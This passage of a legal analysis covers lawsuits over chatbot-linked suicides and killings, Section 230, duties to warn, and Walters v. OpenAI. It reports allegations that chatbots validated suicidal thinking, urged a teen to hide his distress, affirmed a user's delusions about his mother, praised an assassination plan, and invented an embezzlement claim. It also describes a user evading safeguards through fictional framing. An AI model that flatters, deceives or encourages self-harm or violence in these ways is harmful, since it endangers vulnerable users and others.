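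More staff would not fix the mismatch between consumer law and some AI harms. When AI agents break into another company's servers, a state, like the FTC, may find no consumer who was misled or injured. It may then have to base its case on an earlier safety promise that the breach proved false. Florida's courts must also give great weight to the FTC's interpretations of Section 5, so the agency's retreat in the Rytr case could help OpenAI resist claims that it is responsible for what users do with ChatGPT.

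## The Character.AI and ChatGPT suicide lawsuits

Florida's consumer law does not cover claims for a death, and a fine paid to a state does not compensate a family. Bereaved parents have therefore brought their own suits against AI companies, mostly for negligence and product liability. The company behind the Character.AI app settled the best-known early case in January 2026, before trial. By December 2026, one judge in San Francisco was handling 33 suits against OpenAI over suicides and other harm to ChatGPT users.

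### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with bots that play fictional figures, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He grew attached to characters from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with one of the characters.

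His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that the app's design was defective, that the company was careless and failed to warn of the danger, and that it deceived users because its characters insisted they were real people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed every claim to continue except intentional infliction of emotional distress, which she dismissed partly because the company had directed its conduct at Sewell and not at his mother.

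Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. Courts have rejected product claims over video games that allegedly inspired killings, because the harm came from the games' ideas. Conway asked where the alleged defect lay, and relied on a Florida decision that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff in that case was hit by a driver whom the app had allegedly distracted, so the claim concerned how the app worked rather than any idea it conveyed. Garcia complained about sexual messages and remarks on suicide, which are content, but she also complained about the app's design. The design choices that kept her product claims alive included the missing age checks, the lack of any way to exclude indecent material, and the characters' imitation of human habits such as stuttering.

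This line between design and content may be hard to apply, because a feature such as a stutter is both a design choice and part of what the character expresses. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects." If later courts took that reasoning literally, they could reclassify much expression as design.

The defendants also argued more broadly that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how they were alike. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves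 a decision to a language model. Conway did not hold that chatbot output lacks protection, and the company could have raised the argument again later in the case.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls her approach surprising and unfortunate. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the free-speech group FIRE, criticizes a "cursory analysis" and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The critics are right about the history. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed Ozzy Osbourne's music for their son's suicide. But unlike a song, which is the same for every listener, a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just written that he wants to die. A court could protect chatbot output in general and still allow liability for some replies. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court rejected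 the free-speech defense of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and upheld her manslaughter conviction.

A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, and the parties settled before any appeals court reviewed it. In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, without disclosing the terms. No court decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, whether its output was speech or what role Google played. Conway had allowed claims that Google supplied a component and that it knowingly helped to distribute a defective product.

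Conway's ruling still stands, and other courts can cite it but don't have to follow it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits and warned that such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. More suits did follow, many against OpenAI.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died in April 2025. According to Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o, the model he used, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

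The Raines also accuse OpenAI of making dangerous choices before Adam sent his first message. They allege that it removed a protocol that ended conversations about self-harm, told the model to assume that users meant well and, as Florida also alleges, cut safety testing short. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that nobody acted. If they can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have known he was at risk.

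OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It called the death devastating but denied responsibility:

- **Warnings.** ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times.
- **Prior illness.** He had suffered from suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and had said that people close to him ignored his pleas for help.
- **Misuse.** He had got around the safeguards by pretending to write about a fictional character, and had also found information elsewhere.
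- **Terms of use.** OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and require users under 18 to have a parent's permission.

The terms of use probably help OpenAI least. California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and a rule against self-harm suggests the company foresaw it. Misuse usually defeats a product claim in California only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. A jury could still blame Adam in part for evading the safeguards, but California juries divide fault by percentage, so that might reduce an award without defeating the claim.

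Prior illness is a more serious defense because it bears on what caused the death. It also makes these cases painful for families. OpenAI asked the Raines for video of Adam's memorial services, a list of who attended and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the past five years. The family's lawyer called the requests "despicable." Defendants who dispute the cause of a death usually ask about the rest of the person's life, but it is hard to see why OpenAI would need to know who attended the memorial.

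### The coordinated California cases

In November 2025, two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven had died by suicide. The claims included negligence, assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter. California's law against assisting a suicide requires a deliberate act, so the families may have as much trouble proving OpenAI's intent as a prosecutor would under the hacking laws.

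The groups asked for one judge to handle these cases together with *Raine*. Their petition, included with the order in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the design choices that the suits have in common: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, flattery that mirrors the user's emotions, pressure to keep talking, and constant availability. Many of these features also make a chatbot useful or pleasant, and OpenAI can argue this when a court weighs the design's risks against its benefits.

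OpenAI supported the request for coordination, and the Raines opposed it. Coordination spares OpenAI from repeating its arguments in several courts, but the Raines had the oldest case and stood to lose time. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 cases, one of them over a killing, and paused them until a new judge took charge. In August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also names Microsoft as a defendant.

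In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more San Francisco suits, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. The group had grown to 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the grouping as a sign that AI litigation has moved from isolated complaints to large-scale product cases.

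The coordinated suits remain separate cases. Schulman can decide shared questions once, but each plaintiff still has to prove what caused their own loss. Judges handling coordinated suits often try a few representative cases first, and both sides use the results to estimate what the rest are worth.

One question the cases share is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. Conway's order in *Garcia* cites two differing California rulings from 2023. A state judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge examined the features of several social media platforms and found that some could support product claims.

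Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service matters more in California than in many states. Once a plaintiff there shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence claim, the family must prove that OpenAI acted unreasonably. If Schulman ruled that ChatGPT is a service, OpenAI would gain a real advantage, but the negligence claims could continue. The question still appeared to be open in early December 2026, and OpenAI had not faced a jury in any of the 33 cases. No trial date appears to be public.

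### Suicide as an intervening act

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, so nobody else was liable for it. The rule survives in many states, including California and Florida, but with exceptions.

A hospital or jail that holds a suicidal person must take reasonable care to keep him safe, because it can watch and restrain him. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies had no such control over her son. Conway relied instead on the general duty of care, because Garcia had alleged a foreseeable risk that the company could control. The ruling did not decide whether a lack of care had caused her son's death.

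In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death. OpenAI can cite the case to argue that ChatGPT, like the pastors, offered conversation and not medical treatment. The families can answer that they accuse ChatGPT of making the danger worse, not merely of failing to prevent a death.

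A California appeals court described another exception in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A careless defendant can be liable if it caused a mental illness that left the person unable to control a suicidal impulse, but not if the person understood what he was doing and could have stopped. The court was stricter with defendants who meant to cause serious distress. They can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to allege deliberate misconduct, as the Raines did when they amended their complaint in October 2025.

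Even where an exception applies, a family must show that the chatbot was a but-for cause of the death. Proof that the user was already ill does not alone defeat the claim against OpenAI, because the illness and the chatbot may both have been necessary for his death. The claim fails if the jury thinks he would probably have died without the chatbot.

### Why a higher risk may not prove a case

Suppose researchers follow a million users of a companion app for a year, along with a million similar people who do not use it. Of the users, 3 in 10,000 die by suicide, compared with 2 in 10,000 non-users. The app has raised the risk by half, which would alarm public-health officials.

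At those rates, 300 users die. About 200 of them would have died without the app, and about 100 died because of it. If a family can show only that their son used the app, the chance that it caused his death is therefore one in three:

(3 − 2) ÷ 3 = 1/3, or about 33%

A civil plaintiff has to show a more than 50% chance that the defendant caused the harm. On these statistics alone, all 300 families would lose, even though the app caused 100 deaths. They would win only if the rate among users were above 4 in 10,000, twice the normal rate. A federal appeals court applied this doubling test in 1995 to claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects.

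The calculation assumes that the app never prevents a suicide. If it prevented 60 of the 200 expected deaths and caused 160 others, the total would still be 300, but the app would have caused 53% of them. A company that defends its chatbot by pointing to the lives it has saved may therefore weaken its statistical argument, although both the deaths prevented and the deaths caused would be hard to measure.

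Evidence about the individual can change the odds much more. Suppose the app had talked the user out of seeking help in 60 of the 100 deaths it caused, but in only 20 of the other 200. If a family found such an exchange in their son's messages, his death would be one of 80, of which the app caused 60, or 75%. In an actual trial, where nobody could sort deaths this neatly, psychiatrists would study the person's medical history, family life and messages, and the jury would decide whether he would probably have lived.

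Chat logs are unusually good evidence of causation. They can show whether Adam's suicidal thoughts began or deepened as he used the chatbot more, and how he reacted to particular replies. The Raines allege that he wanted his family to notice his distress and step in, and that ChatGPT urged him to hide it. If the log confirms this, it identifies a moment when a different reply might have saved him. Records of the company's automated flags can also show what the company knew and when.

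OpenAI can also use the logs, since they contain the referrals to crisis resources that it relies on. A jury would have to consider when those referrals came and what else ChatGPT told him, because many good replies do not make up for a harmful one at the worst moment.

Some families have trouble getting the chat logs. The Raines found Adam's on his phone, but Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that she had not been allowed to see her son's last words because Character Technologies called them trade secrets. A court can order a company to produce the logs in discovery, but a family may need to see them before it knows whether it has a case.

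### Section 230 when the company's model writes the text

Section 230 covers only information from "another information content provider," which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Under the ordinary meaning of that definition, OpenAI is at least partly responsible for ChatGPT's answers because its model generates them, so Section 230 should not protect the company.

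OpenAI nevertheless raised Section 230 in its answer to the Raines' complaint. A company can argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote in the training data, or that the user's prompts shaped the reply. Courts have held that a service that gives users neutral tools keeps its protection unless it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. A chatbot might be covered if it copies a stranger's forum post word for word, but it contributes far more than a neutral tool does when it composes a personal message encouraging a suicidal teenager.

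Character.AI's maker has a somewhat better argument because users can write their own characters. But Garcia alleged that even those characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

In *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, Stan (2026) wrote that courts had rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots. Conway's order in *Garcia* does not discuss Section 230, so that case is not an example. As of early December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text. The closest rulings concern older technology. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, because the claim attacked the company's own design and not anyone's message. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court held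 that Section 230 did not protect recommendations made by TikTok's own algorithm.

The *TikTok* court reasoned that the recommendations were the company's own speech. That reasoning creates a difficulty for AI companies that also want First Amendment protection, because claiming a chatbot's answers as their own expression makes it harder to argue that someone else supplied them. Character Technologies avoided this problem in *Garcia* by relying on its users' right to hear the answers, which does not require it to claim authorship.

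### Settlement as accountability

A settlement can be the best available result for a family. It brings money years earlier than a judgment and spares parents a trial about their child's illness and their own conduct. Because causation is hard to prove, a settlement may also pay more than the family would win at trial on average. It also costs the company money, even if the company admits nothing.

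Product changes are harder to attribute to a settlement. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025, about two months before it settled. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. The timing suggests that lawsuits influenced both decisions, but the companies were also facing an FTC inquiry, a Senate hearing and bad publicity. A company can reverse a voluntary change unless a settlement or court order forbids it.

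The confidentiality of the *Garcia* settlement terms also weakens their effect on the rest of the industry, because other developers cannot tell how much an unsafe design might cost them. Later plaintiffs have Conway's early ruling but no verdict, no findings about how the app worked and few of the internal documents that a trial would have made public. The companies, for their part, gave up the chance to have an appeals court overturn her approach to speech.

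A family's settlement does not bind the states. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Iowa's suit against OpenAI was one of eight that state attorneys general announced on 14 October 2026. The states filed separately, but they share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. A group of states can demand terms that a single family can rarely obtain. When states settled with the tobacco industry in 1998, for example, they made the companies put millions of internal documents online, where later plaintiffs and researchers could use them.

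## Lawsuits over killings by ChatGPT users

The families in the suicide suits can argue that OpenAI owed a duty to the person who used its chatbot. When a user kills someone else, the victim's family has to show that the company owed a duty to someone other than the user, and that it helped cause a killing the user chose to commit. Two killings in 2025, at Florida State University and in Greenwich, Connecticut, have led to suits that raise both problems.

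### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded several other people on the university's Tallahassee campus. One of the dead was Tiru Chabba, a food-service executive there for work meetings. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student, who pleaded not guilty.

Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026. By then, state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about guns and ammunition, and about when and where on campus he would find the most victims (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Joshi's complaint names Ikner as a defendant alongside the OpenAI companies. Other suits have followed, including one a survivor filed in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

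Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that the user's questions to ChatGPT should not have raised alarms. They were about suicide, assassination attempts on the president and what would happen after a shooting at the university. The article points out that most people who contemplate suicide never attack anyone, and that a student afraid of school shootings might ask the last question. OpenAI's spokesperson said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available elsewhere and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity." Each question looks innocent alone, but it is more worrying when the same user asks all of them, along with questions about ammunition and crowds. A chatbot company that stores the conversations is better placed than a library to notice the pattern.

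In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi answered that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Her lawyers had argued when they filed the suit that OpenAI owed a duty to the public (Waagmeester, 2026, *Alleged FSU shooter was 'co-conspiring' with ChatGPT, new lawsuit alleges*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

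### The killing of Suzanne Adams

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology marketing executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the Greenwich house they shared, and then himself. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him. In chats he had posted online, ChatGPT told him he was sane and put his risk of delusion at "near zero." When he said his mother had tried to drug him through his car's air vents, it said it believed him. It also told him that symbols on a Chinese food receipt referred to her and a demon.

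First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT was a defective product that accepted and built on each of Soelberg's delusions. The suit appears to be the only one over a killing among the first 12 coordinated suits, which are now before Judge Schulman.

In the Florida case, ChatGPT allegedly gave the gunman practical information without being told whom he would attack. Soelberg, by contrast, named the person he feared, but the public chats do not show him telling ChatGPT that he meant to kill her. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest of the chats.

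### The duty to protect a stranger

American courts start from the rule that nobody has to control another person's conduct or warn the people he may hurt. Someone who overhears a stranger planning a robbery has no duty to call the police, even if a call would prevent the crime. One exception is a special relationship with either the dangerous person, as a jailer has with a prisoner, or the victim, as a school has with a pupil. The rule also protects only those who fail to help, so anyone whose own conduct creates or increases the danger owes the ordinary duty of care.

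California's Supreme Court set out the order of these questions in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a suit by athletes whose coach had sexually abused them. A plaintiff must first show a special relationship or show that the defendant created the danger. If the plaintiff shows either, the court then considers whether policy reasons, such as the burden on the defendant, should limit the duty.

OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn, which treats Joshi's suit as a complaint that it failed to help. She has a better chance if she can persuade the court that ChatGPT's answers made the attack deadlier. The Adams estate can make that kind of argument more easily, and has a useful precedent in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station had offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another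 car off the road, killing its driver. California's Supreme Court rejected a free-speech defense and held the station liable to the driver's family because its own broadcast had created the danger. The Adams case differs because Soelberg's killing was murder rather than recklessness, and because OpenAI did not set out to turn him against his mother, whereas the station had set up the race.

### Therapists

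The best-known special relationship comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They let him go because he seemed rational, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Two months later he killed her.

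California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, such as by warning the victim or calling the police. The therapists had objected that nobody can predict violence reliably. The court replied that it required only the skill therapists ordinarily have, and that confidentiality must give way when a patient endangers others.

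Like therapists, chatbot companies receive information that people tell nobody else. A company can also watch for threats and close an account. But it has not examined the user, has no professional standard for judging how dangerous he is, and cannot commit him to a hospital. California's courts have been reluctant to extend therapists' duties even to other counselors, as the pastors' case, *Nally*, shows.

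Victims of a mass shooting face a further obstacle because they are often hard to identify beforehand. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who said he would kill a child in his neighborhood, and he did so within a day. California's Supreme Court found no duty to warn, because he had threatened no particular child and a general warning would have done little good. Chabba, who was only visiting the campus, was no easier to identify. Adams was easier to identify, but a statute now limits California therapists' liability to cases in which the patient communicated a serious threat, and none has been found in Soelberg's public chats.

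Florida law is even less favorable to Joshi. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to adopt *Tarasoff* for a psychiatrist whose outpatient had killed someone. The legislature has since required mental-health professionals to report certain specific and imminent threats to the police, but it has not extended this requirement to chatbots. It would be odd for a court to impose a common-law duty to warn on a software company because it resembles a psychiatrist, if a Florida psychiatrist had no such duty.

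### Gun sellers and publishers

Joshi's claims include negligent entrustment, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*. This is the claim that someone supplied a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it, and it has a strong Florida precedent. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the state's Supreme Court held that a shop that sold a rifle to a drunk man could be liable to the former girlfriend he then shot, even though she had no relationship with the shop.

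The claim depends on what the seller knew or should have known about the buyer. K-Mart's clerk dealt with the man face to face, whereas OpenAI would have had to infer danger from the messages. The traditional rule also covers physical objects, so Joshi may have to establish that ChatGPT is a product before she can use it. A 2005 federal law protects the gun industry, but not AI companies, from most suits over crimes that buyers commit, though it makes an exception for negligent entrustment.

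OpenAI would rather be compared to a publisher. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected claims by mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia. It held that the book's ideas were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. In a rare exception, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that a murderer had followed. But that publisher had conceded, for purposes of the motion, that it intended to help criminals, and nobody claims that OpenAI intended to.

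Comparing a chatbot to a publisher seems right for a single factual answer. The comparison gets weaker as a conversation goes on, because a chatbot receives the reader's questions and writes each reply for that reader, while a publisher never learns who is reading or why.

Joshi's lawyers also describe the gunman as "co-conspiring" with ChatGPT. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the closest tort rule, which makes a person liable for substantially assisting or encouraging someone else's wrong. Ordinarily the helper must know about the wrong. In 2023 the US Supreme Court relied on similar principles to reject a suit against Twitter over an Islamic State attack, partly because the company had treated the group like any other user. ChatGPT's tailored answers are more direct help than Twitter gave, but Joshi would still have to show that OpenAI, and not just its software, knew what the help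 was for.

### The crime as an intervening cause

Even if OpenAI owed a duty and broke it, the user's deliberate decision to kill can break the chain of causation between the company's carelessness and the death. Courts make an exception when the risk of such a crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar, because the lock was meant to keep burglars out.

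California's AB 316 does not settle this, because OpenAI would be blaming a person and not its AI.

Whether a court finds a harm foreseeable often depends on how specifically it describes the risk. Nobody at OpenAI could have foreseen a shooting on that campus on that day, but they could easily have foreseen that some users would ask a chatbot for help with violence. Yao reports a proposal to judge foreseeability at this more general level. Yao accepts that this can help establish a duty, but objects that it does not show how to divide fault among several parties.

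There were warnings before both killings. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to kill Queen Elizabeth with a crossbow in 2021. When he told a companion chatbot on the Replika app about his plan, it replied, "That's very wise." In 2023 the sentencing judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. The Adams estate also has as evidence OpenAI's admission in May 2025, three months before Adams died, that an update to GPT-4o had led the model to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions." OpenAI said it had withdrawn the update. A jury could find it foreseeable that such a fault would lead to violence against someone a user had delusions about.

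Both plaintiffs must also prove but-for cause. Joshi's complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, alleges that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was "a substantial factor in causing the harm." The gunman could have found most of the information elsewhere, so she may be unable to show that he would not have attacked without ChatGPT. But she may not need to if the logs show that an answer sent him to a busier place or at a busier hour, because she can then argue that her husband would have lived even if some attack had still taken place. Soelberg's alcohol abuse and suicide attempts began years before ChatGPT existed, so the estate will need the unreleased chats to show how much his fear of his mother grew while he used it.

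If Joshi wins, OpenAI might have to pay more than its share of the blame. Florida juries usually divide damages by fault, but in 1997 the state's Supreme Court held that a careless business could not reduce the damages it owed by blaming the gunman who shot its customer. The legislature reversed that rule in 2023, but only for suits against property owners, a category that does not fit OpenAI.

### An account OpenAI had already flagged

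On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at her former school and herself. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT conversations about gun violence in June 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The company banned her account but did not tell the police, and she opened a second one.

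Victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting and their families have filed dozens of suits against OpenAI in federal court in California, including 30 announced in early September after mediation failed (Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). British Columbia sued on 21 September. It alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI said after the shooting that its threshold for a referral was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and that the shooter's account had not met it.

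If the allegation is true, OpenAI cannot use its main Florida argument, that it could not have known. But knowledge alone does not create a duty, as the example of the man in the bar who knows about the robbery shows. The plaintiffs must still prove either a special relationship or that OpenAI added to the danger. The second account may help them, because a company that keeps supplying someone it has judged dangerous is more like K-Mart than a bystander. They would have to show that OpenAI knew, or should have discovered, that the new account was hers.

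They must also prove that a report would have prevented an attack eight months later. That depends on what Canadian police would have done with the report and whether they could have kept guns away from her.

A California court may never decide these issues. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses are and where questions about policing, mental-health care and gun regulation arise (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Where the cases are heard could greatly affect compensation, because British Columbia has traditionally allowed families very little for the death of a child. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

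### The privacy cost of a duty to report

Federal privacy law lets a communications provider give police a user's messages if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency threatens someone's life. If the law covers chatbots, it allows AI companies to make these reports but doesn't require them to. A court or legislature could require reporting, but rare crimes are hard to pick out from a very large number of conversations.

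Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 500 are planning a serious attack. Its monitoring software catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of everyone else. It flags 450 real planners and about 50,000 innocent people:

450 ÷ (450 + 50,000) ≈ 0.9%

If the company reported every user it flagged, more than 99% of them would have planned no violence. Some would be novelists, and others would be frightened or ill. An unexpected police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis.

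Human reviewers could remove most of the false alarms, but they would have to read tens of thousands of private conversations. Two ChatGPT users have already sued OpenAI, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). Users who expect to be reported may also stop confiding in the chatbot, so it could no longer direct them to help. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* made the same objection about patients. The economist Griffin Edwards later compared American states and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%, although such comparisons cannot easily rule out other causes.

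A narrower duty would apply only when a trained reviewer has concluded that a threat is credible. It would cover the Tumbler Ridge account if the province has described the staff recommendation accurately, but probably not either of the 2025 killings. Federal law on child sexual abuse material is similar in that online services must report what they find but need not search for it. A company could avoid the narrower duty by employing fewer reviewers, so legislators would also have to require a minimum level of monitoring, which would bring back some of the intrusion the narrower duty was meant to avoid.

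## Two claims that reached a decision: Walters v. OpenAI and Benavides v. Tesla

In nearly all the suits against AI companies described so far, no court has yet decided whether the company was at fault, but two other cases did reach a decision. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit over something ChatGPT made up. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. The man who sued OpenAI offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, while the people who sued Tesla could name several specific precautions.

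### ChatGPT's false accusation

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-news website, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts his exchange with ChatGPT. When Riehl pasted in passages from the complaint, ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access, but after he tried the link twice more, it produced a summary. The summary falsely said that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host and spokesman for the foundation, of embezzling the group's money.

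Riehl sat on the foundation's board, doubted the answer from the start, and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters nevertheless sued OpenAI for defamation, which requires a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court granted OpenAI summary judgment for three independent reasons.

One reason was that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up, and OpenAI's disclaimers had warned him repeatedly. ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link. Walters argued that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, so users reasonably expect facts from it (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*). That may be true of many users, but few get as many warnings in a single conversation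 as Riehl did.

Walters also lost because the answer had not harmed him, as he admitted under oath. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025) explains that he could not get punitive damages either, because he had not first asked for a correction or retraction, as Georgia law requires of defamation plaintiffs.

The remaining reason was that Walters could not show fault. Because he is a public figure on gun rights, he had to prove "actual malice," meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. This is very hard to prove about text that no employee sees before the user does. A plaintiff who had told OpenAI about a false statement that ChatGPT kept repeating would have a better chance. Cason also held that Walters would have lost even under an ordinary negligence standard, which is the part of her ruling that matters most for other AI cases.

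### The missing standard of care

To prove negligence, Walters had to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI fell short. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, he offered no testimony, documents or expert report on this. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters did not contest it.

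Walters mainly argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would sometimes invent facts. Cason replied that this would be "strict liability, not negligence," because OpenAI would owe damages for any mistakes, however hard it had worked to prevent them.

AEI welcomes the ruling and reads it as a finding that OpenAI acted reasonably. But Cason heard evidence from only one side, so the case is a poor guide to how OpenAI would fare against a plaintiff with his own expert. Her decision also does not bind other courts.

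Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks Walters should never have sued, but he also sees problems in the court's reasoning. If disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, almost nobody can sue over a chatbot's false statements. If courts measure OpenAI against industry practice, OpenAI will probably always pass, because a company that large more or less sets the practice. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that disclaimers will stay effective as people trust AI more. She expects harder cases when someone relies on a false answer or spreads it widely.

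Disclaimers should matter less when the harm is physical. In defamation, a disclaimer can defeat the claim by changing how a reasonable reader understands the words. In an injury case, it is only one precaution among several, a jury can find it inadequate, and a bystander may never have seen it.

### Weighing a precaution against the risk

Courts and lawyers often explain reasonable care as a comparison of costs. The best-known version comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that failing to take a precaution is negligent when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

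burden < probability × loss

The relevant probability is the part of the risk that the precaution would remove. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a safeguard against an accident that would cost other people $500 million. If the safeguard averts a 1-in-1,000 chance of the accident, it is worth $0.5 million on average, and the developer can reasonably do without it:

$500 million ÷ 1,000 = $0.5 million

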